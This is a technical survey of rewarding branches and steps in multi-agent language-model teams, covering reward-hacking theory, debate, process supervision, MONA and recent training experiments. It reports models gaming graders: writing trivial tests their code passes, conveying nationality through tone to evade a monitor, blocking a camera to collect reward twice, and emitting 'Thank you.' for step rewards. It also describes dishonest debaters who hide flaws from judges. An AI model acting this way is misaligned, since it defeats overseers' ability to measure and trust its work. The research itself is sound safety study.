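*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) measures a similar problem with probabilities. Suppose one component gives candidate A a 60% chance of winning an election and another gives candidate B 50%. Each estimate is possible alone, but they can't both be right if only one candidate can win. The paper measures the inconsistency as the distance to the nearest consistent set of estimates, which here is 55% and 45%, about 0.07 away. In tests with four mid-tier language models and 1,876 groups of related estimates, 33% to 94% of the groups were inconsistent.

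Finally, small error rates multiply. If the trip has ten parts, each sub-agent is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole plan is right with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A developer who looked only at the branches would see an average score of 95%. To get the whole plan right 95% of the time, each branch would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. With each branch right 95% of the time, the plan would be right 95% of the time if the errors always fell on the same trips, but only half the time if no two errors fell on the same trip.

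### Which causes a better grader would cure

| Cause | Would a better branch grader cure it? | What a check on the combined result can do |
|---|---|---|
| The grader is mistaken about the branch | Yes, if it can find the error | Catch some errors that the grader missed |
| The sub-result answers the wrong question | Only if the grader also sees the user's request | Compare the final answer with the request |
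| The sub-results don't fit together | No | Find the clash or the gap |
| Small error rates multiply | Partly, by making each branch more reliable | Reject a wrong answer so that the team can try again |

A theorem in *Global Coherence* helps explain why grading single branches can't prevent every clash. An agent can guarantee a valid action only if some single action is valid in every situation consistent with what it has seen. The hotel sub-agent hasn't seen the flight, so it can guarantee a match only if one hotel works for every flight. A hotel with a 24-hour desk would work, and training might teach the sub-agent to prefer such hotels. In the carmaker case, reporting both worldwide and domestic sales would also work. Where no such choice exists, a better grade can't create one, so either the sub-agent needs more information or something has to check the results together.

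Another language model may not be enough for that check. Kotawala tried retrieval, prompts about how the possible outcomes divide up, and using a model to combine the estimates, but each of these failed or made things worse. A fixed mathematical procedure repaired the estimates by moving them to a consistent set. *Global Coherence* also relies on ordinary software. The program that runs the agents tracks the remaining budget and which version of a design each agent last read, so it can refuse an order for a beam at the price quoted for version 3 if the design has moved on to version 4. Both repairs work because the rules for budgets and probabilities can be written down exactly. It is much harder to write an exact rule for whether the sections of a research report support its conclusion.

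When errors accumulate, checking the whole plan can also take less work than improving each branch. In the ten-part trip, a grader that catches half the errors and gets them fixed raises each branch's chance of being correct to 97.5% and the whole plan's to 78%. Running every branch three times and taking the majority answer raises the plan's chance to 93%, for three times the work. Checking the final plan and redoing the whole trip if it fails, for up to three attempts in total, raises it to 94% with an average of only about 1.6 attempts. These figures assume that errors are independent, that the majority answer is wrong whenever at least two of a branch's three runs are wrong, and that the final check is never wrong.

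### A bonus that changes the goal

So far, the local grades have only failed to reveal a problem. They can also cause one by letting a worse team earn more reward than a better one. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a sub-agent can write in a hedged style or a confident one. A hedged report admits its gaps, so the orchestrator knows what to check. The team succeeds 70% of the time, but the grader gives hedged reports only 0.6. Confident reports get 0.9, and the team succeeds 50% of the time. The developer trains on the outcome plus the branches' grades, multiplied by a weight λ:

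$$R = \text{outcome} + \lambda \sum_i g_i$$

With one branch, the expected reward is 0.7 + 0.6λ for the hedged style and 0.5 + 0.9λ for the confident one. The confident style earns 0.2 less outcome reward but 0.3λ more from grades, so its total is higher when λ is above 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If three branches all adopt it and the success rates stay the same, the gain from grades is 0.9λ and the threshold falls to about 0.22.

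| Branches | Hedged reward at λ = 0.5 | Confident reward at λ = 0.5 | Confident style wins when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 5.00 | 0.07 |

A developer who chose λ = 0.5 for a single sub-agent would get the hedged style, but the same setting would produce the confident style in a team of three. Longer training wouldn't help, because the confident team gets more of the reward the developer specified.

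The same thing can happen if each sub-agent receives only its own grade plus the team's outcome. Suppose each of the three sub-agents causes a third of the 20-point drop when it switches to the confident style. A sub-agent that switches then loses about 0.067 in expected outcome reward and gains 0.3λ from its grade, so the threshold for λ is again 0.22. Dividing the grades by the number of branches restores the threshold of 0.67, but the developer still has to choose λ without knowing how much the better-graded style will reduce the team's success.

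With only two styles, a small enough λ is safe, but real writing styles vary by degree. Let $c$ run from 0 for fully hedged to 1 for fully confident, and suppose that with one branch the team's success rate is 0.7 − 0.2$c$² and the grade is 0.6 + 0.3$c$. The total reward is highest at $c$ = 0.75λ, so any positive λ makes the best-rewarded style more confident than is best for the team's success. At λ = 0.1 the team still succeeds 69.9% of the time, compared with a maximum of 70%, but at λ = 1 its success rate falls to about 59%.

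### When a proxy reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this problem in general. They compare the true reward with a proxy, which is the reward that training actually uses. In the example, the true reward is the team's success and the proxy is success plus the weighted grades. A policy is a complete rule for how an agent behaves, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy π. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

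$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

In other words, a switch from π′ to π would look like an improvement and make the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the true values of the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each, the proxy ignores some differences but never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and the bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although their combined true value is only 2.5. In this example, leaving details out of the reward is safe only while those details are small compared with what remains.

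Their main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open set, which roughly means that they include some policy along with every small variation on it. On such a set, if the true reward isn't constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two reward functions' directions match, some small change in the frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other, and any open set of policies contains pairs that differ by such a change. The problem remains among nearly optimal policies, because they also contain an open set. Potential-based shaping with its final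 deduction avoids the problem because it preserves the true ranking of policies.

The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists as long as the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs this condition, which the original statement left out. Even when a safe proxy exists, a particular grader may not be safe.

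The theorems apply to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A language-model task of limited length can meet these conditions if the state includes all the text so far. But a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only a thin slice of the possible policies, so the open-set theorem doesn't strictly cover such a network.

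A similar argument still applies to the weights. If the gradients of the true reward and the proxy point in different directions, some small update raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. But training roughly follows the proxy's gradient, and a small step in that direction lowers the true reward only if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. The angle may be much smaller early in training, since many changes that make a report better also raise its grade.

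Skalse and colleagues also caution that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability treats a loss of 0.1 percentage points the same as a complete collapse. It also includes excellent behaviour that the proxy scores badly, which training is unlikely to find and which does no harm if it isn't found.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking less strictly. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is an untrained team that succeeds 60% of the time, and the grades meet the correlation condition, then training that ends at 69.9% would not count as hacking, but training that ends at 50%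 would. This definition is probably closer to what a developer cares about, but it requires measuring the true result separately from the grades.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A better grader fixes grading mistakes only if it can find them, and research on debate suggests that sometimes it can't. Debate is a proposed training method in which two models argue for different answers and a human judges. To keep the judge's task small, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, pick one, and repeat until they reach something the judge can check.

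Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report tests of this with human debaters and physics questions. At first, dishonest debaters could make claims that were each correct but misleading together. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question to each round about which answer was better given all the claims in that round, so that the claims were also judged together.

A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. The researchers called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

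Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the dishonest argument visibly depends on a much harder problem. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

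They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The defender chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Each claim can then be split in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

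A perfect grader would give these claims an average score of 99.9%, although the conclusion is false. A judge who checked 50 of them at random would find the flaw about 5% of the time. If the claims are too hard to settle, checking more of them doesn't help, because the judge can conclude at most that each one is very probably true. An honest argument with many steps looks almost the same, since every step the judge checks is right.

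Barnes extends the problem to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal in which copies of a model answer the parts of a question and the model is trained to match the combined answer. In IDA, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question that includes parts the model can't answer. A supervisor can't always tell such a split from a good one without unpacking the whole tree of questions.

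An orchestrated system could have the same problem even without a dishonest debater. If the orchestrator's reward rises with its sub-agents' grades, it could learn to divide tasks into parts whose errors are hard to see. Checking the whole may then be far easier than checking the parts. The quick test for RSA-2048 refutes the conclusion without locating the false step, but most research questions have no such test.

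### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, states whether its estimate is too high or too low, and earns reward if it is right. The debate continues from that subclaim. The stakes grow each round, and human judgement settles the last one.

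Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which one it is. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is most likely true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same thing in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover can gain very little from errors this small, so it no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

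Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, and that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the argument is obfuscated. At equilibrium, the prover therefore answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small tolerance that also limits how often the assumptions may fail. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

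The honest prover must know the answers to all its subclaims, and the estimator must have abilities similar to the prover's. Training must let the estimator adapt to the prover between the prover's updates. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving adds that the estimator needs to know what the prover knows, and that systematic errors by the human judge can make the scheme fail.

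The most restrictive assumption is stability, which requires that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of the authors found an error in the original main theorem.

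In a task that needs ten sub-results to all be right, any one error ruins the whole, so ρ = 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 for the drug example and 1,000 for the task with ten required parts. Choosing among ten subclaims at random would also take about 1,000 debates, so by this measure the protocol saves nothing on this kind of task, where small errors multiply. The estimator can also need a lot of computation, since the bound on it grows as $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

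If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. This is safe but makes the system less useful. Barnes, commenting on the 2025 version, praised the technical work but argued that it doesn't solve the original examples. She wrote that it was always possible to refuse to trust any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is recognising the honest ones. In the post she was commenting on, Brown-Cohen and Irving had noted that a stable argument is possible when there is enough independent evidence for a claim, but they left open how often such evidence can be found in practice.

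Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a form of debate made models game the judge less on maths problems. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol itself, on long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

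## Experiments on single models rewarded step by step

Researchers rewarded the steps of single models before they tried branch rewards on teams, and most of the evidence still comes from single models. Zhang counts 56 core credit-assignment methods up to July 2026. Of these, 21 are for a single model's reasoning, 31 are for agents that act in an environment or for a mix of the two, and 4 are for several agents.

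The failures in this work probably carry over to teams of sub-agents better than the successes do. If a model can learn to fool a grader of its reasoning steps, a sub-agent can presumably learn to fool a similar grader of its reports. The successes come mainly from mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong and a program can check it. A model also reads its earlier steps before it writes the next one, while parallel sub-agents don't see each other's work. Good results with step rewards are therefore weak evidence that the work of separately rewarded sub-agents will fit together.

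### Feedback on steps against feedback on answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and what they call trace error, which is how often human annotators found at least one wrong step in a solution with the right answer.

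For feedback on steps, they either trained the model to imitate human solutions or used a step grader, a second model trained on human labels for 9,856 steps. For feedback on answers, they either trained the model only on solutions with the right answer or used an outcome grader, a second model trained to predict whether the final answer would be right. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem, then chose one by majority vote or with a grader's scores.

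| Training | How the system chose an answer | Wrong answer | Wrong step, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Right answers only | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then training on the step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |
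| Imitation, then training on the outcome grader | Outcome grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Training on answers alone produced almost as many correct answers as imitation did, with far less human work, but more of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning. For example, one solution reached the right number of face masks through the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

The outcome grader did surprisingly well in the last row. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The trace errors are noisy. The 3.4% figure would be 0% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators marked it wrong,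 and 6.8% if one annotator was enough.

Most of the step grader's benefit came from choosing among finished answers, which by itself cut the error from 22.3% to 14.1%. Also training on the grader's scores lowered it only to 12.9%. When each model gave a single answer, without voting or selection by a grader, the error was 34.4% after training on the step grader, 35.0% after training on right answers, and 31.2% after training on the outcome grader.

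This training also gave the model little opportunity to exploit the grader. The model wrote 96 versions of each step, and the system kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The model then learned to imitate the finished solutions. This cycle ran for at most five rounds.

### A better step grader, without training against it

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made a stronger case for step grading in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and trained a grader based on GPT-4. For each of 500 test problems, the grader scored 1,860 finished solutions, and the top-scoring one was correct 78.2% of the time. The model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained on the grader's scores, so the experiment didn't test step grades as a training reward.

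The annotators mostly saw solutions that the current grader rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. Each contained a mistake the grader had missed, and the annotators stopped labelling at the first mistake. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way gave about 2.6 times as much improvement per label as choosing them at random.

The main comparison with an outcome grader wasn't quite fair, because the two graders learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small graders on identical solutions, using labels from the large step grader instead of human annotators. Graders trained on step labels did better than those trained on answer labels at every data size. On exam questions published after the models' training data was collected, the large step grader chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader and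 61.3% for majority vote.

These results fit with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had far fewer step labels. In the small-grader experiment, a little step feedback also performed about as well as a lot of answer feedback, and step feedback did better once the amounts were similar.

On the easiest problems, the outcome grader got slightly worse as it had more solutions to choose from, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that it would score as correct. The step grader didn't have this problem, though it did accept a probability solution that counted five ways for two people to swap matching balls when there were ten.

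### From choosing answers to training on the scores

A flaw in the grader does limited damage when the grader only chooses among finished answers. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's solutions fools the grader. If the model writes eight solutions per problem, fewer than one problem in a thousand will have a solution that fools the grader. With 1,860 solutions per problem, about 17% of problems will. Training on the grader's scores removes this limit, because each success makes the trick more common in the next batch, and it can eventually become the model's usual answer.

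A model can also learn to exploit a grader that makes no mistakes, because reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in an attempt. If each sound step earns 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and adding five accurate restatements of the problem raises the total to 9.0. Potential-based shaping would avoid this by rewarding the change in a progress score from one step to the next, but a standard step grader scores each step separately.

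DeepSeek tried step graders early in the development of its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which were that general reasoning has no clear unit to call a step, that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and that using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires retraining the judge. R1 learned to reason from rewards computed by fixed rules. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on.

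This is a developer's account of why it abandoned a method, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Its reasons also don't apply equally to teams. The first problem mostly disappears because a branch has a clear beginning and end. The second is probably worse, since a report that summarises dozens of searches is harder to judge than a line of algebra. The third remains whenever a model does the judging.

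### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main fault lies in adding the scores up. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step. Suppose a grader scores two three-step solutions like this:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

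Solution A starts well and then probably makes a mistake. Solution B is clumsy but has no obviously bad step. Ranking by sum puts A first, while ranking by minimum puts B first. Adding another padding step worth 0.9 to A raises its sum to 2.9 but leaves its minimum at 0.2.

Researchers who use step graders to choose answers had already avoided adding up the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which also favours B (0.216 to 0.162). Taking the minimum instead gave 77.6% accuracy, almost the same as the product's 78.2%. Researchers began summing the scores only when they used them for training, where summing is the default.

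PURE keeps the usual training code but reweights each step's score $r_i$ before the code adds them up:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At the paper's setting of 0.1, solution A's reweighted scores add up to about 0.20 and solution B's to 0.60. The steps up to and including the lowest-scoring one each get its score, because they led to it. Later steps get almost nothing.

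Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write planning steps, which the grader scored highly, instead of solving the problem. In one attempt with several wrong steps, summing gave the opening planning step an advantage of +2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. Worst-step scoring gave them −0.14 and −0.32.

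With worst-step scoring, the grader alone trained the model about as well as checking final answers, and needed around 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The paper reports an average of 49.3% for the grader and 48.3% for answer checks, although the five scores listed for the grader also average 48.3%. The highest average, 53.3%, came from using the grader on every problem and adding answer checks for a tenth of them. Most of the gain over answer checks alone comes from one contest, where the combination scored 82.5% and answer checks scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0% and answer checks 45.3%. But the combination also beat answer checks when training two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so some of the benefit is probably real.

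These scores come from the best version saved during each run, and every run that used only the grader later ended in reward gaming. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the grader's reward kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer maths problems with "Thank you." or nothing at all. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening remark scored well even if nothing followed it.

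Two further failures came from elsewhere in the training setup. One choice of baseline penalised solutions with more steps, so the model put everything into a single very long step. In another run, with the grader's rewards doubled, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the final-answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions no reward, but the model began repeating itself in ways their detector missed.

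Worst-step scoring would suit a team whose task needs every branch to be right. It would work less well when branches duplicate each other, because one bad report would lower the score even if the orchestrator had ignored it. Parallel branches also have no order, so no branch could be exempted as a later step. Every branch would get the worst branch's score, which would bring back the main problem of a shared reward.

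### The safety case for grading the process

Some researchers favour step feedback even where it doesn't improve accuracy. *Supervise process, not outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) makes this case for systems in general. Lightman and colleagues cite it for the view that process supervision is inherently safer, because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", while outcome supervision relies on results as a proxy for aligned behaviour. On this view, a model rewarded only for results may find strategies that work but that nobody understands, and some of these may work by corrupting the measurement of results.

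Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction. It could raise its score by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action as it happens, a later change in their preferences doesn't add to the reward for the action that caused it. A developer using an outcome reward could penalise tampering, but only when somebody detects it.

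Rewarding each step depends on overseers who can recognise a good one. A company can reward a chip layout for using less power without knowing how to design one, but grading each design decision takes an expert. The steps a model writes may also differ from the computation that produced its answer. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback where a complete and reliable measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

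Lightman and colleagues note that safety methods often make a model less capable, an effect known as the alignment tax, and that this makes developers reluctant to use them. In their experiments, step feedback made the grader better, so the tax was negative. They did not know whether this would hold outside maths.

### MONA: one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the safety case into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every reward that follows it. Under MONA, the action in state $s$ gets credit only for

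$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s, a) = r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. Training never rewards it for setting up a trick that raises the reward at a later step. Unlike potential-based shaping, MONA deliberately changes the system's goal, on the assumption that the original reward may be wrong.

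The first experiment resembles a two-agent team where one agent's output determines how the other is graded. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code. A grader scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all expect the same output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it scored low on separate high-quality tests. With MONA and the same graders, the measured reward was lower and the score on the separate tests was higher, across ten runs of each method. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the starting model was already good at these problems and Farquhar and colleagues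 told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that avoided the penalty but still scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to use that tone to decide on the loan. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

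Another experiment tested longer plans in a simple grid world. An agent earned reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. When training took enough later steps into account, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

In the version of the loan experiment that matters most for branch rewards, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with a measured result. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the rewritten application, and the rewrite received that decision's score as its reward. The model began gaming the reward again, learning to convey nationality through tone in a way that influenced the frozen copy.

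This reward is close to counterfactual credit, which also rewards a branch for its effect on the rest of the run. Counterfactual credit keeps the team's goal, so if the developer's scoring of the final answer is flawed, a branch can earn credit by helping the team exploit the flaw. MONA removes that incentive, but the overseer's approval is a local grade and has the usual weaknesses of local grades. Which method is safer depends on whether the developer has more reason to trust the final score or the overseer's judgement of a branch.

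MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, since it doesn't optimise total reward. In the coding and loan experiments, the model lost reward it shouldn't have had. In the grid world, the loss was real when the overseer's estimates were very noisy, because the agent then needed to look more than one step ahead to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that MONA would struggle to find anything like move 37 from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, because no overseer would have approved it. Experts at first took the move for a mistake. They proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

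It also does not prevent gaming within one step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. If a sub-agent's whole report counts as one step, inventing a source would be this kind of gaming.

### Step rewards for agents in 2026

Recent work has moved from maths solutions to agents that search, shop or carry out tasks in simulated environments. An agent's run can be very long (Zhang cites a coding setup that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens), and early in training it usually fails. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled runs from a small untrained model and found that 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task, no attempt succeeded, so the model would have learned nothing from them under GRPO. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found that 72.2% of the actions in failed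 runs contained something useful.

Their method, also called TRCA, checks each action against a list of conditions that a language model wrote before training. The agent earns reward for finding relevant information or completing part of the task, and loses some for an action that the environment can't execute. In a task to heat an egg, for example, finding the egg and heating it might each satisfy a condition. No model judges the actions during training, so the agent can't earn reward by fooling a learned grader.

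The agent receives one part of the reward every time an action meets a condition, which could encourage repetition. It receives the other part only the first time, because that part rewards increases in the weighted share of positive conditions met so far. This second part resembles potential-based shaping without the final deduction, so it lacks shaping's guarantee. But the method deliberately lets the agent keep reward after a failed run so that it can learn from the failure.

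This second part had 80% of the weight in training. TRCA takes its way of comparing similar steps from GiGPO, and GraphGPO is the strongest earlier method in the comparison. Task success, averaged over three runs, is shown below.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO | TRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks), 1.5 billion | 77.9% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.3% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
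| WebShop (online shopping), 1.5 billion | 71.4% | 65.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 75.0% | 72.8% | 80.3% | 83.8% |

The environment decides whether a task succeeded, so an agent couldn't get these results just by collecting rewards for conditions. The improvement over GiGPO is substantial, but the improvement over GraphGPO is smaller, and on ALFWorld with the small model it is well within the variation between runs. Removing either part of the reward lowered performance. Rewarding only new conditions cut success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%, so the repeatable part of the reward helped there despite its weakness.

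Zhang and colleagues report results on question answering with search, the task closest to a research sub-agent's. Their method averaged 45.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.5% for the next-best method. This is a modest gain for a single agent, and the final reward still came from checking its answer.

Other recent proposals also try to rely less on a model's opinion of each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step graders bring back the gaming that rule-checked answers had removed, and proposes checking steps with programs. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, software that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a grader that reads ordinary mathematical prose. These labels should be more reliable than a model's judgements, but the grader is still learned, so a model trained against it for long enough might learn to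 exploit its mistakes. For research sub-agents, a program can check that a quoted sentence appears on the cited page, but it's much harder to write one that checks whether the sentence answers the user's question.

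## Training experiments that grade each branch directly

A researcher can test whether local grades help a team by training the same team twice, once with the grades and once on the outcome reward alone, with everything else held fixed. Repeating both training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Five recent projects trained language-model teams with a separate grade for each agent, branch or action. Two of them include a version trained on something close to outcome reward alone, but neither reports repeated training runs for that comparison. The other three mainly compare the graded team with an untrained or partly trained one.

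### Penalties for leaving the brief

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleaner of the two tests. One model acts as both main agent and sub-agent. It works in a main thread, opens a branch when it reaches a self-contained sub-task, and returns a short message when the branch ends. The system then drops the branch's intermediate steps from the model's context and keeps the message. Branches run one at a time and can see the main thread, so their results should fit together more easily than those of parallel sub-agents.

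The training rule starts from the outcome and subtracts penalties from particular tokens:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\max(0,\; R_i + Q_{i,t}) - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's average and standard deviation. $Q_{i,t}$ is the penalty on token $t$, and the maximum keeps a penalised score from falling below 0. The penalties are:

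- −0.2 on every token of a branch that did work outside its brief. A small model, GPT-5-nano, judges this from the brief and the returned message.
- −1 on every token of a turn in which a tool call failed.
- −1 on the main thread's tokens once that thread fills more than half of the context limit, except in turns that open a branch.

Only the penalty for straying from the assigned task applies to a branch as a whole. The penalty for a long main thread applies to the orchestrator, and the penalty for failed tool calls applies to individual steps.

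The reward can't go below 0, and a failed attempt already scores 0, so the penalties only reduce the reward in successful attempts. A sub-agent therefore can't earn reward by satisfying the grader's criteria when the team fails. If half of a group's attempts succeed, an ordinary token in a successful attempt has an advantage of +1, and a token in a branch that strayed from its brief has +0.6.

The penalty can still favour worse behaviour when the difference in success rate is small. Suppose the team succeeds 50% of the time when a sub-agent keeps strictly to its brief, and 60% of the time when it also follows up useful leads outside it. Following the leads earns 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on average, less than the 0.50 for keeping to the brief. It would earn more only if it raised the success rate above 62.5%. The sub-agent could also avoid the penalty by leaving the extra work out of its message,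 since GPT-5-nano judges only the brief and the message.

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model with and without the penalties. They tested it on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with its own collection of checked documents, and on the 500 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified.

| Measure | Untrained | Outcome reward | Outcome reward with penalties |
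|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus: success | 42.0% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Finished within the context limit | 80.6% | 73.8% | 93.5% |
| Branches that kept to their brief | 77.4% | 76.2% | 89.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: success | 49.2% | 56.4% | 58.0% |
| Finished within the context limit | 78.1% | 61.2% | 96.2% |
| Branches that kept to their brief | 47.3% | 41.9% | 75.4% |

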